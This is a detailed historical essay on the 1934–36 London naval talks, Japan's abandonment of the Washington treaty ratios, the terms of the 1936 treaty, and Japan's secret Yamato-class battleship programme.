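The argument was sound about incentives, because a government that gains new terms by threatening to leave has a reason to threaten again. But it also depended on the Japanese public blaming its own navy for a failure in London. The Fleet Faction had gained strength since 1930 by telling the public that foreigners had treated Japan unfairly, and it could have made the same claim if the delegation had come home with nothing.

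MacDonald did not think the Japanese needed concessions at all. He thought they wanted to show that Yamamoto had stood his ground to the end, in which case sending him home with nothing would not have hurt the militarists. He preferred to make the Japanese state definitely, in writing, what they meant by ending the treaty and how they saw future relations in the Pacific.

While MacDonald and Simon were briefly away on the floor of the House, Craigie urged the Americans to be patient and give Japan "enough rope". He said a moderate in Tokyo who wanted an agreement would warn his opponents that if Japan broke away, it would drive Britain and the United States together and gain nothing in the long run. That warning would be useful only while there was no common front against Japan, so the two governments should avoid any appearance of one. Craigie added that many people in Britain feared trouble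 with Japan and would blame their own government if British and American stubbornness seemed to have caused the break.

His argument depended on moderates still being able to change the decision, a condition he had set himself a few months earlier. By November Ōsumi's purge had removed the leading moderates from the navy, and the moderates still in the Foreign Office could do little more than soften the language. Craigie's point about British opinion was stronger, and Davis admitted that the two governments had opposite problems at home. American newspapers were accusing his delegation of making concessions, while the British had to convince their public that they had given Japan every reasonable chance.

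Davis suggested suspending the talks by telling the Japanese that ending the treaty was too serious a step to discuss further without time for thought. He compared the step to an attempt to scrap the Covenant of the League of Nations. Simon said the two governments differed only on method, but Britain also had more to lose. MacDonald said Britain was in the "front firing line" and would bear the first attack in European waters as well as in the Pacific. According to Davis, some people in Britain still thought the country should avoid a break with Japan at all costs, since it could not obtain an American guarantee. Hall, who also cites the British record, has MacDonald adding that Britain could very simply renew its treaty with Japan. Hall reads this remark as a veiled threat, but it does not appear in the American minutes.

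The meeting ended without a decision to stop the talks. The British were still waiting for Tokyo's reply to several questions, and Simon also had a difficult debate on India and a royal wedding ahead of him. Papers Past's *Worth Continuing* gives the public account, that both delegations thought the talks worth continuing.

### The sloping line

Four days later, British ministers approved a last offer. Chamberlain again took the lead, over the Admiralty's opposition. He wanted Japan to put off its naval expansion for about six years while Britain built an air force and army that could deter Germany.

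The new plan kept the declared programmes, but no treaty would make them binding. It also gave up Britain's insistence on the 5:3 ratio. Japan could gradually close the gap with Britain, making no significant gains until after 1942 and much faster ones from then on. Officials called this the "sloping line". It went a long way towards meeting Matsudaira's objection to a permanent, contractual inferiority. In return Britain would have gained several years to arm, but only if Japan kept to a programme it was legally free to abandon.

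Matsudaira and Yamamoto were willing to examine the technical details, but stressed that they had no instructions and were not committing their government. They also refused to set aside the common upper limit. Hall concludes that the Japanese wanted only to buy time and avoid bad feeling before they gave notice. The U.S. State Department's published summaries of Davis's telegrams partly support him. Matsudaira told Davis on 27 November that his instructions were to keep the conversations going and prevent a breakdown. But Davis thought that Matsudaira himself hoped for a basis for agreement, and on 3 December he had the impression that Japan might consider a temporary arrangement for the two years before the treaty ended.

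The American position was an equally serious obstacle. Britain and the United States insisted on parity with each other, so a Japanese fleet catching up with Britain's would also have been catching up with America's. Hall writes that the British did not tell the Americans about the sloping line. But on 11 December a British official told the American embassy that Britain and Japan were discussing building programmes for 1937–42, and asked for the American programme. Hull's State Department refused the next day to discuss it.

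The World War II Multimedia Database's *American and Japanese Delegates to the Preliminary Talks*, a long photograph caption, gives figures for these programmes. The figures call for caution because the caption cites no sources and because, according to it, Matsudaira and Yamamoto refused to accept responsibility for the Japanese column.

| New construction, 1937–42 | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
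| Capital ships | 6 | 2 |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy cruisers | 0 | 0 |
| Light cruisers | 131,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Destroyers | 37,500 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Submarines | 17,500 tons | 60,000 tons |

In the last three categories the two programmes are nearly equal, at 186,000 tons for Britain and 180,000 for Japan. If every capital ship and carrier had been of the ordinary maximum size under the 1922 treaty, 35,000 and 27,000 tons, the whole British programme would have come to 450,000 tons and the Japanese to 250,000, or 56 per cent of the British. Japan would have accepted a large inferiority in the ships it called offensive and built heavily in those it called defensive. Its new submarines alone would have exceeded the 52,700 tons it was allowed under the 1930 treaty, though Hall reports that in October it had talked of needing up to 120,000 tons if the powers kept their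 battleships. If the figures are right, the naval experts had found a building pattern that gave each side much of what its war plan required, but they had not solved the problem of principle. The figures cover only new ships, so they do not show how large the whole fleets would have been.

Hall calls the middle course "the pursuit of a mirage". He thinks the British chose it because it was the middle ground in their own cabinet, and that they could neither coerce Japan nor persuade it to change its policy. Japan's refusal on 19 November supports his view of the first offer. The sloping line is harder to judge because Japan did not formally answer it before the talks adjourned.

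### Yamamoto and Standley

Yamamoto had little freedom to bargain. Davis told the British on 23 November that the admiral had come with "very definite and limited instructions" and could make no real concessions. Matsudaira had hinted as much and suggested that the powers could meet under better conditions once Japan had given notice.

Yamamoto talked privately with Admiral William Standley, the chief of naval operations and the senior officer in the American delegation. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, they met mostly over bridge, and Standley learned of the building programmes there and from Admiral Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy. According to the same account, Standley told Chatfield that the American programme for those years very nearly matched the one Chatfield had shown him, but would not predict American policy after Japan left the treaty.

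Yamamoto was still exploring the subject nine days after the talks adjourned. British Official Wireless reported that on 28 December he met Chatfield and Craigie to discuss Tokyo's reply to his request for instructions on technical questions. The same day, Davis telegraphed that Yamamoto had raised technical questions in a conversation with Standley. Davis thought Yamamoto was sounding out the Americans on his own initiative. He guessed that Yamamoto hoped to draw up a plan, which his government might propose, to extend the limits on certain categories of ship for a further period.

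If Davis was right, Yamamoto, the officer Tokyo had sent to end the ratios, was looking for a way to keep some limits. But this is one American's interpretation, and Yamamoto had no authority to offer anything. The conversation had more effect on Davis than on Japanese policy, and Davis asked Hull to keep it in mind when deciding how to answer Japan's notice.

### The search for partners

Japan did not want to be the only power to give notice. In a confidential talk in November, Matsudaira asked Simon whether it was necessary for Japan to act alone. Simon took this as a request from Tokyo that Britain join in, prompted by the hostile comment abroad. He refused because he considered the step premature. He said that the treaty did not require anyone to give notice that year, and that if the powers agreed on a new treaty, it could replace the old one.

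Davis had heard that Matsudaira had also asked the French whether France and Italy might join Japan's notice, and that the answer was unfavourable. In early December French and Italian diplomats told the Americans that their governments had declined formal Japanese inquiries. A joint notice would have let Japan present its departure as a general decision to replace an outdated treaty. After the refusals, Japan had to take sole responsibility for ending it.

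France refused for reasons of its own and did not defend the treaty strongly. When it acknowledged Japan's notice in January, it added that it considered the Washington treaty ultimately inadequate. Hull's State Department formally expressed regret. The French ambassador explained that his government had been thinking of Europe, where France had accepted a low limit in 1922, not the Pacific.

### The end of the talks

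The delegations were still meeting while Japan prepared its notice. In December Time's *International Words of Warning* reported that the Emperor had approved the draft and sent it to the Privy Council. Davis told Matsudaira on 5 December that the Americans would treat the notice as the end of the conversations. Hull wanted to adjourn with no commitment to resume, but Roosevelt wrote on 7 December that the talks were worth continuing until the end of the month if necessary, because Japan would then bear the responsibility. The British wanted to settle the basis for another meeting before adjourning.

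The three delegations compromised by adjourning before Japan gave notice to leave the treaty. On 19 December all three met jointly for the first and only time, with MacDonald in the chair, and agreed that Britain could invite the others to reconvene, but set no date. In their communiqué, reported in Papers Past's *Hope Not Abandoned*, they described the talks as useful preparation that had never been meant to reach a firm conclusion.

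### The notice and the replies

On 29 December Ambassador Saito called on Hull with four documents: the formal notice ending the treaty, a *note verbale* (an unsigned diplomatic message), and advance copies of two press statements. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had wanted all the powers to give notice together, but none had accepted, so it was "constrained to act singly". He said Japan had no intention "to proceed to naval aggrandisement or to disturb international peace", and would work for a just and fair new agreement.

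The promise had no legal force. When the British asked whether they could refer to the note in their own reply, Hull questioned Saito, who said that Hirota had meant him to deliver it orally and that it was not part of the notice. In a telegram of 3 January, which the State Department published, Hull offered to show the British his copy but would not let another government cite it as something he had passed on.

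In a telegram of 28 December, Davis recommended a short acknowledgement and a fuller statement in the new year, because an immediate full statement would seem provocative. He argued that the Americans should not harm future negotiations by "tying a can on Japan" for doing something it had a legal right to do. He wrote that Japan had acted illegally by breaking the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, in which the powers had promised to respect China's independence, but that this was a separate matter.

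Hull spoke at once because he had learned that Saito would give the press 1,200 words on Japan's case. His tone was mild. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) accepted that any nation could choose not to renew a treaty and called the notice "a source of genuine regret". He answered the complaint about prestige by saying that the treaties had not infringed anyone's sovereign rights, since each government had accepted its proportion voluntarily. He restated the American objection to equal armaments and offered no new terms. He said that the treaty would remain in force until the end of 1936 and that the United States was ready to negotiate whenever a satisfactory agreement seemed possible.

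## Japan's withdrawal and the treaty that replaced the ratios

The conference that Japan's notice had made compulsory opened in London on 9 December 1935, twenty days before the deadline. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy had about a year to agree on a replacement for the ratios.

### Five weeks on one proposal

The delegates elected the British foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, as their president. Time reported that Admiral Nagano refused to discuss anything else until the others conceded parity. The common upper limit therefore came first on the agenda and stayed there for five weeks. Time also reported that in December Japanese correspondents in London revived the rumour of a 5:4:4 ratio, with Japan and the United States as equals behind Britain. Davis worried that Japan was making progress in private talks, but nothing came of them.

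When the delegates returned on 6 January, the Americans wanted to know quickly whether Japan would agree to anything else if it did not get the common upper limit. The U.S. State Department's summaries of its telegrams show that Anthony Eden, who had replaced Hoare, also wanted to settle the matter early. On 10 January he told Davis that the Japanese had seemed concerned to hear that Britain was ready to discuss and decide on their proposal. France and Italy had practically agreed to join in rejecting it. The Japanese now wanted the conference to take up other subjects before parity, the reverse of Nagano's demand in December, and the British refused.

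The change reflected a quarrel in Tokyo. The navy wanted to withdraw the delegation at once, while the Foreign Ministry wanted to avoid blame for a complete break. Grew thought they differed over tactics but agreed on aims. On 13 January the foreign minister, Hirota, confirmed that he had won the argument against an immediate withdrawal. The conference's First Committee was due to return to the Japanese proposal that day, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Delegates in London* (1936), but the decisive meeting took place on 15 January. In the meantime Matsuzo Nagai, a Japanese delegate, told the Americans that Japan wanted to leave in the friendliest spirit.

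### The meeting of 15 January 1936

Monsell chaired the committee's meeting on the afternoon of 15 January, and Nagano again explained the common upper limit. He said that one of its aims was to create a state of "nonaggression and nonmenace". Davis replied that such a state already existed among the treaty powers, then argued that equal fleets would not make them equally secure. Every other delegation also objected. The Japanese and the Americans had both arranged beforehand to give their statements to the press, as Davis told Washington that day, so neither expected to change the other's mind. The committee adjourned, and the Japanese delegation told the British, as hosts, that it was leaving the conference.

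The Japanese spokesman blamed the "adamant opposition" of the other delegates, according to Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws*. He said Japan did not intend to build up to the British and American level, although American building up to the treaty limits made it uneasy. In Tokyo, Hirota said Japan had been left no choice but to withdraw, but would keep to the spirit of disarmament and did not want a building race, the New Zealand Herald (1936) reported.

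According to Papers Past's *Japan's Withdrawal*, people close to the conference in London took the unanimous rejection as proof that the proposal was impractical, and regretted that the Japanese had come with such narrow instructions. The Spectator's *Japan and the Naval Conference* (1936) argued that Japan could never have expected Britain and the United States to accept the proposal. It predicted that Japan would gain only a technical release from its inferior ratio, because the Americans would build enough to keep their lead and the cost of competing would strain Japanese finances.

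Japan had made a breakdown almost certain by making equality a condition of any other agreement. But the American delegates had instructions that ruled out any increase in Japan's overall ratio, so Nagano would have made little progress with them even if he had been more flexible. American officials disagreed about Japan's motives. Davis disputed Senator Key Pittman's reported view that Japan had left to start a naval race, and the head of the State Department's Far Eastern division then disputed parts of Davis's analysis.

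### The powers that stayed

On 18 January the State Department told Davis that Japan's departure had greatly reduced American interest in the conference, and that the European powers should take the lead. Two days later it passed on Roosevelt's view that they should still seek an agreement within the existing tonnage limits, with an escape clause in case Japan exceeded them.

France and Italy, like Japan, did not want to renew the ratios. In 1922 each had accepted a limit of one-third of Britain's capital-ship tonnage. In May 1936 Davis told a Senate committee that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the old limits and ratios. The delegates therefore turned to limits on the size and guns of individual ships.

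These talks took another ten weeks. The British and Americans disagreed over the calibre of battleship guns and the size of cruisers, and each side assigned a naval officer to look unofficially for a compromise. In February a French delegate offered to initial a treaty that would take effect only once certain political questions in Europe had been solved. Davis replied that the United States could not sign on that condition. Italy was at odds with Britain over the Italian invasion of Abyssinia, and its delegates told the Americans that they had political reasons for not signing but would describe them as technical.

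German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland on 7 March 1936, but the British decided to finish the naval treaty anyway. Britain, France and the United States signed it on 25 March, with Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. The treaty set no fleet totals, so it did not cover Anglo-American parity. Davis and Eden therefore confirmed that principle in an exchange of notes, which Roosevelt had suggested they need not publish.

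### What the treaty of 1936 required

The treaty, whose text is in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, has five parts. Part I defines the types of ship, and Part II limits the size and guns of new ships. No article limits the number of ships a navy may have or their total tonnage.

| Type of ship | Limits of 1922 | Limits of 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if any Washington power refused) |
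| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons (two of up to 33,000), 8-inch guns | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns, until 1943 |
| Capital-ship total for Britain, the United States and Japan | 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000 tons | none |

Until 1943 no party could lay down a capital ship of between 10,000 and 17,500 tons. Cruisers were limited to 8,000 tons, so no party could build a gun-armed warship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons. Admiral Chatfield valued such rules because they kept warships to standard types and discouraged innovations that Britain might not be able to match. He wanted to prevent designs like the German "pocket battleship", a small ship with heavy guns.

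The new treaty would limit battleship guns to 14 inches only if every party to the Washington treaty agreed, including those that had not signed the new one. They had to agree before the new treaty came into force, and by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Otherwise the limit would be 16 inches. Japan could therefore raise the limit for everyone by declining, although Nagano had once proposed 14 inches.

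Part III replaced the Washington rules on exchanging information with a system of advance notice:

1. In the first four months of each year, every party told the others how many ships of each type it planned, and the calibre of their largest guns.
2. At least four months before laying a keel, it sent the ship's displacement, dimensions, speed, engine power, guns and torpedo tubes.
3. If it then made an important change to the design, it had to report the change and wait another four months.
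4. It reported the date of the keel-laying and, after completion, the ship's final particulars.

The other governments could not veto a ship, but they had time to design a response. The treaty provided no inspectors, so the system relied on each government to report honestly.

Part IV set out the exceptions. A party at war could suspend its obligations. Article 25, the new escalator clause, applied if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits on capital ships, carriers or submarines. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others what it proposed and why, and they would then consult on how to keep departures from the limits as small as possible. Three months after the first notification, each party could exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. The 1930 clause had let a party respond to how much an outsider built as well as to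 the size of its ships.

A separate article let a party change its building programme if other circumstances threatened its security. Another party's construction within the treaty limits did not count as such a circumstance, however many 35,000-ton battleships it laid down.

The final part of the treaty kept it in force until the end of 1942, provided for a conference in 1941, and let Japan and Italy join at any time.

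### Why limits on ship types survived

The treaty limited each ship to 35,000 tons and set the same gun limits for every signatory, so no government had to defend an inferior figure at home. The signatories accepted these common limits on ships though they had refused a common upper limit on the size of each fleet.

The new treaty set no limits on total fleet size, so the balance between fleets depended on each country's money and shipyards. Britain and the United States expected to outbuild Japan, so they gave up little by dropping those limits, and France escaped the low total it had accepted in 1922. All three could save money, since a navy has less need for a 45,000-ton battleship if its rivals will not build one. Davis told the senators that the older treaties had failed because they were rigid, and that a more flexible one might last longer.

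This arrangement was worse for Japan than the ratios because it would have removed the legal limit on the number of American ships while stopping Japan from building bigger ships to compensate. At the five-to-three building rate that Vinson had promised, Japan would have needed ships of about 58,000 tons to match the total tonnage of American ships of 35,000 tons each. In December 1936 the American embassy in Tokyo reported that naval attachés there thought Japan could build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons. The theory, according to the embassy's telegram, was that such ships might make existing types obsolete and so give "qualitative parity".

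Japanese officials gave a different reason for refusing. They said that navies would compensate for limits on ship size by building more ships, so limiting types without limiting totals would lead to a race in numbers. This was a reasonable prediction, and the treaty allowed such a race.

### Germany accepts 35 per cent

Six months before the London conference opened, Germany accepted a much lower ratio than the one Japan was rejecting. In an agreement of 18 June 1935, Britain and Germany fixed the German navy permanently at 35 per cent of the British navy's total tonnage. Hitler had offered the figure himself, overruling his naval chief, Admiral Erich Raeder, who thought it too low.

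Germany started from a far worse position than Japan. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 had forbidden it submarines and allowed it only six armoured ships of up to 10,000 tons, six light cruisers of up to 6,000, twelve destroyers of up to 800 and some small torpedo boats. Without the torpedo boats, that fleet came to about 106,000 tons. If Britain used its whole allowance under the treaties of 1922 and 1930, 35 per cent of it would be about 421,000 tons, four times as much. The ratio ended the inferiority imposed at Versailles and gave Germany much room to build. The British Admiralty thought that Germany could not build a fleet of that size before 1942.

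Japan had little headroom. Prestige also worked in opposite directions, since a fixed ratio released Germany from Versailles, while Japan resented its own.

Hitler also hoped that giving up a naval challenge would win him a British alliance against France and the Soviet Union. The British wanted to regulate German rearmament, which they were not prepared to stop by force. They consulted neither France nor Italy, although 35 per cent of Britain's capital-ship ceiling came to 183,750 tons, slightly more than the 175,000 that France had accepted in 1922.

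Hitler denounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, four weeks after Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence. By then he could no longer expect a British alliance. The agreement had lasted less than four years. It ended well before the Admiralty expected Germany to be able to fill its allowance, so it is unknown whether Germany would have obeyed the ratio once it could exceed it.

### The limits expire

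The limits on fleet size ended on 31 December 1936. A navy with more old cruisers, destroyers or submarines than the 1930 treaty allowed was due to scrap the excess just as the limits disappeared. In July, Britain used the treaty's escalator clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers. Japan then said it would keep extra submarines, and the Americans objected that it had no legal right to do so unless it used the clause too.

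Japan complied, following the procedure to the end even though it had decided to leave the system. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that on 17 December an official of the Japanese embassy told the State Department that Japan was prepared to invoke the clause, and mentioned that the Americans had suggested it. Japan gave formal notice on 28 December, three days before the limits ended, for 15,598 tons of submarines. Added to its allowance of 52,700 tons, this gave Japan about 68,300 tons, still less than its naval staff wanted.

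The British also tried to save the non-fortification clause. In September 1936 they proposed that the three powers renew it but allow themselves to modernise and extend their existing fortifications. Britain had a practical interest in the change. In January the naval journalist Hector Bywater had warned that new American bases in the Pacific might force Britain to restore Hong Kong's outdated defences, according to Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*.

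Officials of the State, Navy and War Departments decided not to discuss renewing the freeze, and the United States told Britain on 25 September that it would not take part. Hull had been willing to keep the freeze only if a new treaty preserved the ratio with Japan, and no such treaty had been made. Both parts of the 1922 exchange, the ratio and the freeze, therefore ended, and the United States could fortify Guam and the Philippines.

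Early in 1937 Roosevelt was considering an initiative to ease tension in the Far East. His officials set out the arguments for and against neutralising the Pacific islands in a confidential paper, which Hornbeck sent to Grew in Tokyo [*The Chief of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs (Hornbeck)*].

The new treaty was due to take over on 1 January 1937, but all its signatories had to ratify it first. Roosevelt had ratified it in May 1936, while the French waited for the result of talks with Germany. UK Parliament's *Treaty between His Majesty in respect of the United Kingdom* (1936) dates the French ratification to 24 June 1937 and the Canadian and Australian ones to 29 July. No general treaty therefore limited the size or number of new warships for almost seven months.

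### Japan declines the 14-inch gun

Britain asked Japan on 18 January 1937 to accept the 14-inch limit. Japan first replied that it opposed a qualitative limit without a quantitative one but would consider the matter further, Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. The British also planned to ask Japan to avoid building anything that would force other powers to use the escalator clause, according to a U.S. State Department telegram. They believed Japan was the only power still opposed to the 14-inch limit.

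The Japanese foreign minister refused on 27 March, five days before the deadline, as Eden confirmed in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70* (1937). The United States then made its own request and got the same answer in June. The maximum gun calibre for the signatories therefore became 16 inches. A Tokyo correspondent wrote that nothing had made the Japanese navy more willing to give up "the advantages of liberty and secrecy", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937).

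Other countries accepted limits on ship types. In 1937 Britain signed agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union that had similar provisions, so Japan was increasingly isolated in refusing them.

### The request of February 1938

By early 1938 reports persisted that Japan was building, or planned to build, battleships over the limit. One member of parliament asked Eden about ships of 43,000 tons. On 5 February Britain, France and the United States separately asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were false, and warned that they would otherwise resume their freedom of action. Eden explained the request in the Commons on 7 February (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8*, 1938).

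According to the note in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), Britain would have to assume that Japan was exceeding the limits if it did not reply by 20 February or left out the information. Britain was addressing a weakness in the escalator clause by treating silence as sufficient reason to act. The signatories could use the clause only if a country outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, but such a country had no duty to report its ships.

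Japan refused a week later. According to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, its reply called the request unfair because Japan had not signed the treaty the three powers were citing. Japan said exchanging information would not bring fair disarmament without limits on total tonnage, which it offered to discuss at any time. In an accompanying statement, it added that a country with small armaments compared with Britain and America could not risk disclosing its plans. Papers Past also quotes a Japanese spokesman, Noda, as saying disclosure "would bind us qualitatively".

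Japan was right that it had no legal duty to answer, and Noda had a point when he said that the three signatories had begun to expand their fleets within about a year of ratifying. But the reports that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons were true. It had laid down one far above that size in November 1937, three months before it told the three governments that its silence did not prove it was building such ships.

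Officials in Washington saw the reply as a challenge to an unlimited race. A *New York Times* correspondent wrote that the United States would use the escalator clause whatever the others decided, but wanted to avoid appearing to compete with Japan alone. He added that Britain and the United States might have accepted a common upper limit in principle if they had been sure Japan would not build up to it while they stood still. In his view, Japan had never given that assurance.

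The other two governments were more cautious. On 18 February the Foreign Office said it hoped the Americans would not act before an exchange of views (Johnson 1938, *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*). A U.S. State Department telegram shows that the French told their partners they had not been able to confirm that Japan was building such ships, and asked them to consider how the first departure from the treaty would affect the powers that kept to it. The French probably had Germany in mind, since the limits in its agreement with Britain could hardly survive if Britain abandoned its own limits.

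In a protocol of 30 June 1938, the three governments raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The escalator clause had worked as its drafters intended, because the signatories agreed on a new limit instead of abandoning limits. Article 24 let a party at war suspend its obligations, and the treaty lost its practical effect when war began in Europe in September 1939, more than three years before the treaty was due to expire.

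## What the three navies built after the limits ended

When Britain, France and the United States raised their battleship limit to 45,000 tons in June 1938, Japan was already building two battleships of 64,000 tons. Its navy had ordered the design of these ships, the *Yamato* class, in October 1934, the same month its delegates arrived in London to propose abolishing or drastically reducing capital ships. The end of the limits let Japan build the largest battleships in history, but it also let the United States build warships with an industry many times the size of Japan's.

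### The Japanese programme of 1934

Japan's navy began to expand while the limits were still in force. In 1934 it obtained a four-year programme of 48 ships, and the government allotted about 432 million yen for them and another 33 million for aviation. *Imperial Japanese Navy (IJN)* lists two cruisers, two aircraft carriers, fourteen destroyers, sixteen torpedo boats, four submarines and ten smaller or supporting vessels.

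Several of these ships could change type once the limits had gone. The navy turned the two oilers in the programme into aircraft carriers before the war. It designed the two cruisers, *Tone* and *Chikuma*, with 6-inch guns, which would have made them light cruisers under the 1930 treaty, but completed them with 8-inch guns. It also replaced the 6-inch guns on the four earlier *Mogami*-class cruisers with 8-inch guns. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018), a design history that draws on a Japanese constructor's papers, treats this as a deliberate method of Kikuo Fujimoto, the head of the navy's design department. These six cruisers brought Japan from the twelve heavy cruisers of the 1930 treaty to eighteen, the number the treaty had allowed the United States.

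Fujimoto also fitted heavy weapons into small hulls, as the Naval General Staff wanted. In March 1934 the torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in a storm because its design was not stable enough. Investigators held the staff equally responsible, since it had demanded too much armament for the hull. In September 1935 a typhoon cracked the hulls of several other ships. Without a limit on displacement, the staff could have its heavy weapons in hulls large enough to carry them.

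### The design of the *Yamato* class

The idea of a giant battleship predated the 1934 dispute. In September 1929 Fujimoto's rival Yuzuru Hiraga sketched a ship of 62,000 tons with nine 45-centimetre guns, ignoring the treaty limits. The work that led to the *Yamato* class began in 1934, before Japan gave notice to leave the treaty.

| Date | Work on the battleship | Treaties and negotiations |
|---|---|---|
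| April 1934 | Designers start work on 46 cm and 51 cm guns | Japan is bound by a limit of 16 inches (41 cm) |
| July 1934 | Two sketches, of 50,000 and 67,000 tons, with 46 cm guns | The government has not yet adopted the common upper limit |
| October 1934 | The naval staff orders a design with at least eight 46 cm guns | Yamamoto presents the common upper limit in London |
| December 1934 | Studies continue | Japan gives notice |
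| March 1935 | First official plan | The treaty has 21 months left to run |
| March 1937 | Final design; the navy orders *Yamato* and *Musashi* | Japan refuses the 14-inch gun limit |
| November 1937 | The shipyard at Kure lays down *Yamato* | The limits have been gone for ten months |

The Washington treaty limited only what a power could build or acquire, so designing the ship did not break it. Navies also prepare designs they never build, and a treaty abolishing battleships could still have stopped this one. But the order of October 1934 weakens the claim that Japan hoped to get rid of such ships. While its delegates were calling battleships offensive weapons, the staff was asking for the most powerful one anyone had yet planned. Its requirements included a speed of 30 knots and armour that could resist 46 cm shells fired from 20 to 35 kilometres away.

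Japan's foreign minister refused the 14-inch gun limit on 27 March 1937 because the navy had already settled on 18.1-inch guns.

*Yamato* and *Musashi* were part of the 1937 programme, Japan's first for the period after the limits ended. It provided about 807 million yen for new ships, nearly twice the 1934 sum, and included two large aircraft carriers and eighteen destroyers. Each battleship had a standard displacement of 64,000 tons, 83 per cent above the old limit of 35,000, and displaced about 70,000 tons fully loaded. The navy planned five ships of the class but completed only two as battleships. It converted the third into an aircraft carrier after losing the Battle of Midway in 1942 and, according to Rikukaigun's *Yamato class battleships*, broke up the fourth on the slipway.

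### Size as a substitute for numbers

Japan could not expect to win a naval race on numbers. By one estimate, the United States had 32.2 per cent of the world's industrial production in the 1930s and Japan had 3.5 per cent. According to Lengerer and Ahlberg's *Capital ships of the Imperial Japanese Navy, 1868-1945*, the navy recognised that it could not improve on the 5:5:3 ratio once a race began, so it tried to make each of its ships superior.

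Fujimoto's plan relied on the locks of the Panama Canal, which could not take a ship more than about 33 metres wide or 300 metres long. Japanese engineers made five design studies of the largest American battleship that would fit, all with 16-inch guns, so Japan chose 18.1-inch guns and armour to match. An equal American ship would be too large to use the canal. Fujimoto still expected the Americans to adopt 18-inch guns by about 1941, and he wanted gun mountings that could later take 20-inch weapons. He hoped to have eleven battleships with 20-inch guns by 1951.

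Nagano had told the London conference that no navy could risk being inferior to any other. By 1936 he was navy minister, and he told a secret session of the Japanese parliament that freedom of design would bring an advantage that "obviates the necessity for numerical equality", according to a report by the American naval attaché that NavWeaps quotes.

Under the square law of combat, a fleet's strength rises with the square of its numbers but only in simple proportion to the quality of its ships, so Japanese ships had to be much better to make up for smaller numbers. If Japan has J ships, the United States has A, and each Japanese ship is q times as effective as an American one, the fleets are equal when qJ² = A². Japan would need ships 2.8 times as effective with 60 per cent of the American numbers, four times as effective with half, and eleven times as effective with 30 per cent.

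A larger gun would make this calculation inapplicable only if it let Japan fire from beyond the enemy's reach, because the model assumes that every ship can hit every other. The advantage in range was small. In 1945 American staff officers credited *Yamato* with 45,000 yards, against 42,000 for their own 16-inch battleships.

Three ships of the *Yamato* class together displaced 192,000 tons, more than five American ships of 35,000 tons (175,000) but less than five of 45,000 tons (225,000). Once the Americans used the escalator clause to build 45,000-ton ships, building five for Japan's three would again put them ahead in total tonnage.

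Japanese naval aviators objected to building the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* and argued for carriers instead. American aircraft sank *Musashi* in October 1944 and *Yamato* in April 1945. NavWeaps records only one occasion when *Yamato* fired its guns at enemy ships.

### What secrecy achieved

The Japanese navy forbade its designers to write down the true calibre of the guns, and official papers called them a "special type" of the existing 16-inch gun. Foreign attachés in Tokyo still learned early that the ships were large. In January 1938, a month before the three governments asked Japan for assurances, the American attaché reported two battleships "of considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons". His British, French and German colleagues guessed 45,000 tons. Nearly all of them assumed the ships would carry 16-inch guns.

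Wartime intelligence was at times worse. In October 1942 the U.S. Office of Naval Intelligence estimated the *Yamato*-class ships at 35,000 tons, and a sheet in the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Japanese Naval Ordnance* (1943) still listed *Yamato* with 16-inch guns. Analysts concluded from aerial photographs taken in February 1944 that the ship had 18-inch guns and displaced at least 60,000 tons, though the experts they consulted called such a ship impractical.

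Outsiders also overestimated how many ships Japan was building. Time's *Naval Problem of the Orient*, published before the United States entered the war, credited Japan with eight new battleships and four battlecruisers under construction. Japan laid down only four battleships between 1937 and 1940.

Secrecy kept the Americans from answering with an 18-inch gun, which suited a plan to win one decisive battle. But the ships could do little to deter the United States, because nobody in Washington knew how powerful they were. The three governments still reacted, raising the limit to 45,000 tons partly because Japan would not say what it was building.

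### The American and British programmes

American battleship building resumed in 1937 with *North Carolina*, a ship of 35,000 tons. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 had authorised a fleet only up to the treaty limits, and Congress went beyond them in two large steps:

- The Naval Act of 17 May 1938 raised the authorised strength of the navy by 20 per cent, or about 265,000 tons. Of this, 105,000 tons were capital ships.
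- The Two-Ocean Navy Act of 19 July 1940 added 1,325,000 tons, an increase of about 70 per cent.

The second act alone authorised more tonnage than the 1,186,200 tons allowed to the United States under the treaties of 1922 and 1930, and 74 per cent more than Japan's entire allowance. The end of the treaty limits removed a legal obstacle to both acts, but the wars in Asia and Europe persuaded Congress to pass them. Congress passed the first in response to Japan's invasion of China in 1937 and the second a few weeks after Germany defeated France.

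Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and built five ships of this *King George V* class. They had 14-inch guns because Britain had chosen the weapon before Japan's refusal raised the limit to 16 inches. The first entered service in December 1940. The long ban on new battleships had helped to close the Armstrong and Beardmore shipyards, so Britain had less building capacity than in 1922 when it resumed construction, and it had to arm against Germany at the same time.

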